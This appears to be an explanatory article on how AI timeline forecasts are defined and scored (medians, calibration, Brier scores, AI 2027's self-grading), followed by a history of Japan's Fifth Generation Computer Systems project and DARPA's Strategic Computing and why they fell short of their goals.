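# What failed AI forecasts teach about near-term timelines for transformative AI

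## What a dated AI forecast says and how it is scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to estimate when machines will reach a given level of ability or have a given effect on the world. Researchers have put dates on machine intelligence since the 1950s, and most of the dates that have come due passed without the predicted machine being built. Governments, survey teams, forecasting tournaments and investors now produce dates as well, and some of the nearest dates come from the people building the systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, notes that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

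A dated forecast is a claim that a specific event will happen by a specific time, or that it has a given probability of happening by then. Resolving the forecast means checking whether the event happened in time. Stating and resolving a forecast are both simple for a question such as tomorrow's weather, but difficult for machine intelligence.

### The parts of a forecast

A dated forecast has a target, a date or probability, some evidence, and a step that leads from the evidence to the target. All four are easy to see in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The target was "transformative AI", and Karnofsky gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036). Karnofsky held the 10% figure with moderate confidence and was highly confident only that the chance was at least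 1%.

Karnofsky used three kinds of evidence: a survey of AI researchers, estimates of when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain, and long conversations with three young researchers who were also friends. Each required a separate inference to reach a forecast of transformative AI. The survey respondents had given a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions within about 20 years. Karnofsky reasoned that such machines would very probably count as transformative, so the chance of transformative AI should be at least as high. But he thought the respondents had answered off the cuff, and he put much more weight on the conversations, in which he and his advisers tried to list the remaining technical obstacles.

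A forecast can go wrong in any of these places, for example by drawing a bad inference from a real trend or a sound one from a worthless survey. It can also leave a part out. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" but gave no definition of AGI, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade that. The omission is odd because Benaich grades his old predictions strictly, and every condition counts when a prediction has several. By that rule, two of the previous year's ten predictions came true, five came partly true and three failed.

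### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but more detailed definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues define it, much as OpenAI's charter does, as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They admit that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments). For that panel, it defines AGI far more exactly, as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

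AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to exclude jobs such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage. An earlier survey used the same term for a weaker standard, a machine that does most professions as well as a typical person, so the two surveys' dates refer to different events.

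Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that brings on such a change. It could do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or for more than half of all wages, at roughly human cost. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the change. A system that excels at a few sciences but does everything else badly might therefore be transformative without being AGI. A system could also meet a definition of AGI inside the company that built it, yet change nothing outside for some time.

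The choice of target can change a forecast date by decades, even when the same people answer. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and expected AGI by 2050. Superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047. The gap was larger in the AI Impacts survey, which gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although most readers would consider the two descriptions similar.

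Informal predictions are worse because nobody writes the target down. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) describes two researchers who answered the same interviewer's question about human-level AI. Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a person. Nils Nilsson replaced it with a question about when machines could do around 80% of human jobs. If each had only named a year, readers would have compared the two years even though they referred to different things. Websites that collect forecasts, by contrast, need a checkable target, so they narrow it. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the forecast dates earlier, since a narrow target is easier to hit.

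### The median date

People who say they have "a five-year timeline" usually mean a median date, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no well-defined mean arrival date.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% over all later years and "never". The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027, while the median is the end of 2030. Both accurately summarize the same forecast, but they are almost four years apart.

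Newspapers confused the mode with the median in their coverage of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the scenario's overall pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians, or with another output of the model, and reported the difference as the change in the authors' forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives like-for-like figures. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, to December 2030, and Lifland's to January 2035, but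 both had started later than the headlines implied.

A median date that passes without the event is only weak evidence against a forecast, because about half of all events should arrive after a well-calibrated forecaster's medians. Suppose one person gave an event a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and another gave it 10%. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the evidence favours the second person by only 1.8 to 1, since they gave that outcome 90% and the first person gave it 50%. If the first person had said 90% by 2030, the ratio would be 9 to 1. Repetition also strengthens the evidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster has only a 1 in 32 chance of seeing five unrelated events all arrive after their medians.

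Many median dates are also conditional. The expert panel's 2050 date applies only if a majority of panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If one person held both views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (80% of 50%), and their unconditional median would fall somewhere in the later 2050s. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown would leave them untested.

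### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events they give a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and so on. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one person gives 30% to an event, another gives 90%, and the event does not happen, the first scores 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

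| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so shading the number up or down worsens the expected score. A single score still proves little, because the person who said 90% may have been right about the odds and unlucky. Forecasters therefore average the score over many questions.

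Calibration alone shows little skill, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by always giving the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. A forecaster can get a better Brier score by moving away from the base rate in the right direction.

Nobody has a score for forecasting AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has come true. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and warn that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

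### Too early and too late

A forecast is too early if its date passes before the event happens, and too late if the event happens first. The well-known failed AI forecasts were too early. In its 2015 review, AI Impacts expected predictions of human-level AI to be biased toward early dates, by something on the order of decades, partly because optimists are more likely to become AI experts and predictions of near dates are more likely to be published.

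Recent forecasts about particular abilities have often underestimated progress instead. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. They gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. If the solution stands, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, slightly worse than the score of the person who gave a 90% chance to something that didn't happen.

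A forecast that is too late fails when the event occurs, but one that is too early fails only when its date has passed. In December 2026 the researchers' forecast of 2054 already looks bad, though how bad depends on the probability they gave to the first two years. No one can yet mark "AGI 2027" wrong. A count of failed forecasts at any time will therefore miss some overconfident ones whose dates haven't passed.

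### Judging a forecast before its target arrives

The National Academies observed in a 2010 study of technology forecasting that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate. Until the predicted event happens or the date passes, the only way to check the forecast is to look at milestones that should be reached first if it is on course.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario. They compared each quantity it had predicted for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as a speed, where 100% means that reality kept pace with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. Their headline figure was about 65%, averaged over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lowest figure, which was also the least flattering to their scenario.

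Checking benchmark forecasts is worthwhile, but it tests the evidence for a timeline more than the step from that evidence to the timeline. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a group of forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. They predicted 2025 scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for AI systems, and their median forecast was mostly accurate on the benchmarks related to AI research. That accuracy is a reason to trust their next benchmark forecast, but a much weaker reason to expect HLMI by 2030, because someone could predict every score correctly and still be wrong about what the scores imply for the rest of human work.

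### What short-timeline arguments claim

Short timelines are the view that AGI or transformative AI is likely within about ten years. The usual argument is that AI abilities are growing along measurable trends, the causes of this growth will persist for some years, and AI will increasingly speed up its own development. The evidence includes benchmark scores, growth in the computing power and money used for AI, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. More recent arguments add the revenue of AI companies and uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a kind of work. Some forecasters first predict an intermediate milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather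 dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and then estimates how long it will take to get from there to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead first relied on time horizons but now prefer uplift, because it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

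## The Fifth Generation project: what Japan planned for 1992 and what it built

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began funding the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Its engineers had ten years to build the prototype of a new kind of computer that stored knowledge as rules and reasoned from them. The planners also expected such computers to be in wide use during the 1990s and to understand speech, pictures and everyday language. The engineers built inference machines that ran at roughly the planned speed, but they did not build computers that could understand people.

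### The plan

In the mid-1970s MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit it supported, to study a computer that broke with existing designs. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces much of the official history, which Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's planners, wrote for JIPDEC. The study ran from 1979 to 1981, and about a hundred committee members held well over a hundred meetings. Earlier national computer projects had aimed to catch up with foreign technology, but MITI now wanted original science and accepted the risks.

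Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo chaired the committee. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) lists professors, government researchers, engineers from Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric, and a manager from Fuji Bank among the members.

JIPDEC's (1982) summary shows how the committee arrived at its date. The committee began with what Japan would need in the 1990s, such as higher productivity in farming and services, lower energy use and help in caring for an ageing population. It then listed "seeds", technologies that seemed ripe, such as denser chips, larger memories and research on AI and pattern recognition. Given these needs and seeds, the committee thought it "quite natural to hope" that a radically new kind of computer would appear in about ten years. This inference does not use the pace of earlier AI research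 or include a probability.

Furukawa gives the plan's engineering goal as a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel, making between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS, explained below). The plan also had a much larger vision of computers that would accept speech, drawings and documents, converse in everyday language, write their own programs from a plain description, and learn and infer as people do. In the words of JIPDEC's summary, their intelligence would "approach that of a human being". The committee named five basic applications: machine translation, question answering, speech understanding, picture understanding and problem solving. Western accounts of the time gave figures for two of them, 90% accuracy for translation between Japanese and English and 95% for continuous speech.

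The committee presented its plans to Japanese and foreign specialists at a conference in Tokyo on 19–22 October 1981. Moto-oka collected the papers in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*. They include separate research plans for inference, knowledge bases, the human interface and computer architecture. The invited lecturers included Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis. Feigenbaum soon became the project's best-known interpreter in the West.

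### The institute, its staff and its money

In 1982 the government and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. Its director was Kazuhiro Fuchi, a government researcher who had chaired the planning group on theory. He borrowed about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, from Japan's leading computer companies for three years each. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, visited them and wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that the arrangement was as innovative as anyone could ask.

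ICOT stayed small for a national project. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, counts around 100 young engineers. Michard (1992) puts the laboratory at about 200 researchers by its last year, including some foreign visitors.

MITI paid the whole research budget, and JIPDEC's *Japan Computer Quarterly* (1993) gives the figures. The first stage, from 1982 to 1984, covered basic technology and cost 8.3 billion yen. The second, from 1985 to 1988, produced small and medium-sized subsystems and cost 21.6 billion yen. The third was for the complete prototype and cost 24.3 billion yen. MITI had planned three years for this stage but added a fourth, 1992, for evaluation and improvements, so the ten-year project took eleven. The total was about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by Ishikawa's conversion. Annual spending rose from 400 million yen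 in the first year to 7.2 billion in 1991.

### Logic programming and the logical inference

The planners based both the machines and the software on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and leaves the computer to work out what follows. Most programs instead list the steps that the computer must carry out. The main logic programming language was Prolog, which grew out of French research on machine translation. A complete Prolog program can be three lines long:

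```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yuki).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yuki. The third is a rule, in which ":-" means "if". X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some person Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks whose grandparent Hana is, the computer matches the question to the rule and splits it into two: whose parent is Hana, and whose parent is that person? The first fact gives the answer Ken, and the second gives Yuki.

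Each successful match between a question and a fact or rule counts as one logical inference, so this answer took three. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) likened an inference to a single IF/THEN statement and estimated that the large computers of the day could make no more than 100,000 inferences per second, and an Apple II personal computer about 100. By that estimate, the planners wanted a machine 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as a large computer of 1983.

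They wanted that speed because a system with many facts and rules has many possible matches to try, and a conventional computer tries them one after another. A logic program specifies what follows from what but leaves much of the order of checking open, so many processors could in principle follow different branches at the same time. Fuchi (1987), in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, explained that inference combines knowledge written as rules, so a fast parallel inference machine would also be a machine that processes knowledge. ICOT's researchers expected this machine to replace the general-purpose computer.

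The family example also shows the main difficulty. A second processor cannot usefully search for Y's children until the first has identified Y. Someone has to specify when a processor should wait, and Prolog provided no way to do so.

### PSI, KL1, PIM and PIMOS

ICOT first built the Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI), a single-processor computer on which its researchers could write logic programs. ICOT aimed to match the speed of the world's fastest logic programming system, a version of Prolog on a large DEC computer. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, a 1984 overview by Gaines, gives the target as 30,000 LIPS by December 1983. PSI reached about 35,000 LIPS, and ICOT made about 100 of the machines. PSI's successor, PSI-II, ran at 330,000 LIPS in a cabinet one-sixth the size. JIPDEC attributes most of the speed gain to a better compiler and changes in the machine's design.

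For the parallel machines, ICOT needed a language that could make processors wait for one another. One of its researchers, Kazunori Ueda, studied languages designed in Britain and Israel and produced a simpler one, Guarded Horn Clauses. Each rule begins with a guard, a test that must succeed before the computer may use the rule. If the data for the test have not arrived, that piece of work pauses until they do. In the family example, the search for Y's children would pause until Y had a value. Guarded Horn Clauses became the core of KL1, the project's main programming language. Furukawa called it the project's most important achievement, because one group could then build hardware for KL1 while another wrote software in it.

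William Dally, a computer scientist at MIT, saw the results of the second stage at a Tokyo conference in 1988 and described them in the US Office of Naval Research's *ONR Far East Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989). The largest machine at the time, the Multi-PSI, joined 64 PSI-II processors in a grid, with hardware that moved work from busy processors to idle ones. Nobody at ICOT could tell Dally how long the processors took to exchange messages, but he had the impression that it was slow. The next design, the Parallel Inference Machine (PIM), was meant to reduce this problem by grouping processors in eights around a shared memory. ICOT's ultimate goal was a PIM of 128 such groups, or 1,024 processors.

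Dally admired the engineering but found few new ideas in it, and thought that most of ICOT's solutions would work only for logic programming. He also had mixed views of the operating system, PIMOS, which he considered more a logic programming environment. Its main feature was a way to stop a failure in one part of a program from ending the rest. *Achievements of the FGCS Project*, ICOT's 1992 list, describes PIMOS as "the first truly practical parallel operating system" and as applicable in principle to machines with up to a million processors, though ICOT never built a machine on which to test that figure.

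### Targets and results

| Item | Planned in 1981 | Position in 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | About 100 million LIPS |
| Processors | 1,000 in a prototype system | About 1,000 across five models, 512 in the largest |
| Translation | A machine translation system | Outside the project; the dictionary work had become a separate project |
| Speech | An applied speech understanding system | No speech system among the main reported results |
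| Pictures | An applied picture and image understanding system | No picture system among the main reported results |
| Expert systems | Systems for question answering and problem solving | Experimental programs, for example for legal reasoning |
| Duration | 10 years | 11 years |

The speed result depends on what counts as an inference. *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, a 1992 outside assessment, gives a PIM about 100 million LIPS and concludes that the project had "more than reached" its original performance goal, though it concedes that these might not quite be "the original LIPS". The change of language is one likely reason for that caveat. Prolog can go back and try another rule if the first leads nowhere, whereas KL1 commits to a rule once the guard succeeds, so an inference takes a different amount of work in each language.

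The figure is plausible. Furukawa's numbers imply about 200,000 LIPS for each PIM processor, so 512 of them would make about 100 million if all stayed busy. But "more than reached" is generous, because 100 million was the bottom of the planned range. The top was 1 billion LIPS, which Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach around 2000, about eight years late, if chips kept improving at roughly their past rate.

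The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted a critic who called the 64-processor machine "quite a step down" from the 1,000 processors first announced. ICOT then made up much of the gap. It produced five models of PIM, including one with 512 processors and one with 256, according to the Information Processing Society of Japan's Computer Museum. The total of about 1,000 that ICOT reported was therefore a sum over separate models, and the 1,024-processor machine that Dally had heard about is not among them.

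Translation dropped out of the project long before 1992. Fuchi told a machine translation conference in 1987 that the project "does not directly include machine translation", which had become a likely future use of its technology. By then, a separate national project was developing a large electronic dictionary that the Fifth Generation researchers had first conceived. Fuchi could show a faster way to work out the grammar of a sentence. On one English test sentence, a new program took 1.75 seconds, against 112.5 seconds for an older one. This was an advance, but the test covered only grammar. The sentence had five possible analyses, and a translator also has to know which one the writer meant.

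Speech and pictures left even less trace. JIPDEC's closing account sorts the research results under four headings, none of which concerns either one: the PSI machine, constraint logic programming (which can also solve equations), the parallel inference system, and concurrent logic programming. Philip Treleaven, a London computer scientist and an invited lecturer at the 1981 conference, considered the project a major success. But in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (1992), he conceded that some estimates for breakthroughs in speech had been "over ambitious".

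ICOT built working expert systems for legal reasoning, computer-aided design, theorem proving and genetic data analysis, which ran on the parallel machines. Ehud Shapiro, the Israeli researcher whose language had helped to inspire KL1, wrote in *Report* (1992) that ICOT had reached its technological goals and that the programs proved the approach practical, but not that it was clearly better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the short time left for applications, but more on ICOT's decision to write the programs itself, in an artificial setting, when the people who needed them should have written them.

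### What others said Japan had promised

Most Western readers learned of the project from the press or from *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book by Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Gaines complained in 1984 that much of the press coverage confused the Fifth Generation project with a separate eight-year project, also funded by MITI, to build a supercomputer for numerical calculation. Fuchi tried to correct the confusion, telling Creative Computing (1984) that the purpose was to develop basic technology and that the real impact would be on personal computers, not supercomputers.

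Feigenbaum and McCorduck made predictions that went well beyond the plan and did not come from MITI's engineering goals. In The New York Review of Books, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted their descriptions of a robot that would bathe and feed old people and listen to their stories, a mechanical doctor that patients could talk to more freely than to a human one, and a newspaper that would learn what made its reader laugh. They also predicted that intelligent weapons possible within a decade would make the smart weapons of 1982 look like wind-up toys. The robot, the doctor and the newspaper had no dates in the passages Weizenbaum quoted, so nobody could have judged those predictions wrong in 1992.

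One of the book's main claims, in McCarthy's summary, was that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, which did not happen. By 1986, ICOT and JIPDEC had opened a centre to study and promote AI because companies were trying out expert systems but had no established method for developing them, and observers doubted that they would spread further. *The great race*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor in August 1983, said that machines "capable of intelligent reasoning" would arrive in ten years if all went to schedule.

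The Japanese planners exaggerated too, and the idea of near-human intelligence came from them. In JIPDEC's summary, the computers' intelligence would "approach" a human being's, and in the passage that Gaines quotes from the 1981 conference volume, it would "match" it. Moto-oka, the chairman, promised that the computers would take over physical labour and that "distortions in values will be eliminated". The book jacket's claim that the machines would "make judgments, and even understand the written and spoken word" was hardly bolder than JIPDEC's own list of functions. But the formal goals, as Furukawa described them, covered only the prototype, and ICOT later reported its results against those goals.

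Some contemporaries correctly predicted that the project was more likely to deliver its hardware than machines that could reason. McCarthy wrote in 1983 that building parallel machines for logic programming was a "straightforward engineering task" that would almost certainly succeed. He doubted that ten years would be enough for the larger goal, because parts of it, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". Weizenbaum expected remarkable hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs, and saw little chance of machines that reason and understand in the usual sense of those words.

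### The end of the project

ICOT presented its results at a conference in Tokyo on 1–5 June 1992. Its own account, *Aim of the Project*, describes the prototype as complete and "ready to challenge new and larger knowledge processing applications". Foreign researchers assessed the work at a workshop during the conference, and their written comments were mostly positive. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* ranks ICOT's work "on par with the best in the world".

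These verdicts need some discounting. Shapiro, one of the evaluators, described the workshop as an effort by the "Logic Programming Mafia" to persuade the two MITI officials present to extend ICOT. As far as he knew, the speakers had not coordinated, but one after another they praised the project and asked for more time. They worked in the same field and had reasons to want its largest laboratory to survive. Their praise is better evidence about the quality of the research than about whether the project met its aims.

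Newspapers judged the project by its larger vision. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a *New York Times* story of 5 June 1992 reporting that the project was "fizzling to a close" without having met many of its goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. Fuchi told the paper that critics had called the project reckless ten years earlier and were now complaining that it had failed to achieve its grand goals. Even JIPDEC's Yuji Yamadori, introducing Furukawa's history, wrote only that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992.

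In the week of the conference, MITI announced that anyone, including foreigners, could have the project's software for free. This fitted the original aim of contributing to world science, but few people could use the software because most of the programs ran only on ICOT's own machines. The one version for ordinary Unix computers was good for learning KL1 but too limited for large programs. After the project closed in March 1993, MITI began a two-year effort to move KL1 and PIMOS to Unix machines. The *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers the software, although some programs no longer run on current computers.

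## Why the Fifth Generation project missed its goals

Observers have blamed the Fifth Generation project's shortfall on its fixed ten-year plan, its specialised machines, the machines' lack of knowledge, the shortage of customers, and the politics behind the goals. These were all present at once in Japan, so they are hard to separate by studying Japan alone. But other governments responded with their own programmes, including the American Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued similar abilities by different methods and had written target dates.

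### How other countries responded

Feigenbaum praised the project at the 1981 conference in Tokyo. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense, warning of the threat from Japan. Garvey, a historian of AI, sees these warnings as a new way of raising money. The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had cut its AI funding in the early 1970s, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. The threat of a foreign rival was more likely to restore that funding than further promises were.

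Thirteen American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas. DARPA launched Strategic Computing in 1983 and spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years, according to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), which DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. Britain put about $500 million into its Alvey programme. The European Community's programme, ESPRIT, had $1.5 billion for five years, and Garvey thinks the size of the American budget helped to inspire it. All three public programmes cost more than the Japanese project that had prompted them.

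Roland and Shiman write that Japan's computer plans alarmed many in Congress more than the Soviet Union did, and that for computer scientists the Fifth Generation was "both a threat and a lever" for funding. McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* complained of "apocalyptic language" that implied only one country's computer industry could survive.

The race argument claimed both that reasoning machines were feasible within about ten years and that Japan would get them first. Evidence that Japan was trying hard supported only the second claim. The West's evidence for the first was the early success of expert systems and the Japanese committee's own hopes. A government could still sensibly pay to insure against a small chance of Japanese success. But governments on three continents were funding the same goal, and observers could easily take this as a sign that the goal was near, although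 most of the spending was a reaction to a single plan.

### What became of Strategic Computing's dates

Robert Kahn, who conceived Strategic Computing, thought nobody could schedule research of this kind. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would pay only for specific products with target dates, and Cooper prevailed. The programme would build an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. DARPA published the dates in *Strategic Computing* in October 1983.

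The targets for DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle came partly from bargaining. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA manager Clinton Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers far too conservative and raised the numbers by about 20%. The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who oversaw DARPA's vision research, still considered the vehicle "a real stretch".

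| Area | Goal in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1,000-word vocabulary by 1988; 10,000 words from any speaker by 1992 | 1,000 words in real time, with over 90% accuracy, by 1987; managers never lowered the final goal |
| Vision | Recognize landmarks in simple terrain by 1988; carry out reconnaissance in a changing scene by 1992 | In 1986, shadows and low sun still confused the test vehicle on a road |
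| Expert systems | 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second | DARPA scaled back its expectations within about four years |
| Land vehicle | Up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h | One of the programme's biggest disappointments |
| Pilot's assistant | Advice in real time during combat | Ran at one-sixth of the necessary speed in a 1988 simulation; never finished |
| Battle management | Planning help for naval commanders | By 1987, cut some 15-hour tasks at Pearl Harbor to 90 minutes |

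Speech recognition advanced by using hidden Markov models, statistical models that a program fits to recordings of people talking. Progress was much slower in expert systems and much of the vision work, which depended on people writing down what the machine needed to know. Some of these systems were still useful in narrow applications. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, repeats their claim that one logistics planner, used in the 1991 Gulf War, saved more money than the whole programme cost.

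The predicted date for the vehicle was wrong by decades. *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving* extrapolated from a later military programme and concluded that competent driving on ordinary roads would take another fifteen years.

### One approach for ten years

The New York Times story that Watkins reprints blamed Japan's persistence in pursuing long-term goals, usually a strength. Logic programming had seemed a wise choice in 1982, but by 1992 the computer industry had gone in another direction.

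ICOT showed some flexibility by replacing Prolog with KL1 along the way, but it never reconsidered logic programming itself. Treleaven defended that choice, arguing that the planners had no alternative in 1982, when neural networks were "a good seven years away". Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal values to fit examples. Even seven years was optimistic. Gwern cites the explanation of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, that the computers of the time were thousands of times too slow and the datasets thousands of times too small.

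DARPA's experience suggests what a more flexible plan would have achieved. It funded several competing designs for parallel computers and, after about four years, moved to end its contracts with two expert-system companies. When machine intelligence did not arrive, its managers continued the successful parts as a programme in high-performance computing. That flexibility preserved useful research but did not produce intelligent machines. Japan's commitment to logic programming therefore better explains why industry had little use for the project's results than why its computers could not understand people.

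### Special machines and ordinary chips

DARPA's planners wrote in 1983 that better circuits would make single-processor computers at most 20 to 30% faster each year. At that rate, they would become about 6 to 14 times as fast in ten years. The Japanese planners wanted a gain of at least 1,000-fold, and a special design with many processors looked like the only way to achieve it.

Ordinary microprocessors did much better than DARPA expected. From the mid-1980s they improved by about 50% a year, or nearly 60-fold over ten years. Furukawa's history, in Kahaner, shows that ICOT's parallel machines could not keep up. A processor in the 1992 Parallel Inference Machine was only about two and a half times as fast as one in the 1988 Multi-PSI, while an ordinary chip improving by 50% a year would have become five times as fast in those four years.

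The special machines also limited how many people could use the software. Shapiro reported that everyone at the 1992 evaluation workshop seemed to agree, and that some speakers called the heavy spending on hardware a mistake. ICOT planned to release the first Unix version of KL1 for ordinary users in September 1993, six months after the project closed.

Cheaper and faster chips would have given KL1 more users, but there is little reason to think they would have given its programs common sense. As Gwern points out, computers later far exceeded Strategic Computing's speed targets, but expert systems gained nothing useful from the extra power.

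### Faster inference without more knowledge

An inference machine can only combine the facts and rules it has, and in the 1980s people had to write most of them by hand. In a passage Gwern quotes, Roland and Shiman estimate that the medical expert system MYCIN took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, the 30,000 rules DARPA wanted would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. DARPA's planners identified writing rules as the slowest part of building an expert system and hoped better software would automate it.

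Even with enough rules, a faster computer helps less than one might expect. If ten rules could apply at each step of a chain of reasoning, each additional step multiplies the number of possible chains by ten, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Good rules of thumb can narrow the search, but people have to supply those too.

This is the best explanation of the missing abilities. It fits both countries and accounts for the exception, speech recognition, which improved by learning from recordings. McCarthy foresaw the problem in his 1983 review, and Feigenbaum himself later conceded that the first generation of expert systems had proved narrow, brittle and isolated.

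### Few users

Ten years after Feigenbaum's book, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) reported in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* that the machines ran at 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range. They also called KL1 an excellent system for logic programming on parallel machines. But ICOT's applications were only demonstrations. Feigenbaum and Shrobe concluded that the Japanese computer manufacturers had become disenchanted because the project lacked programs that customers found effective and its language was outside the mainstream.

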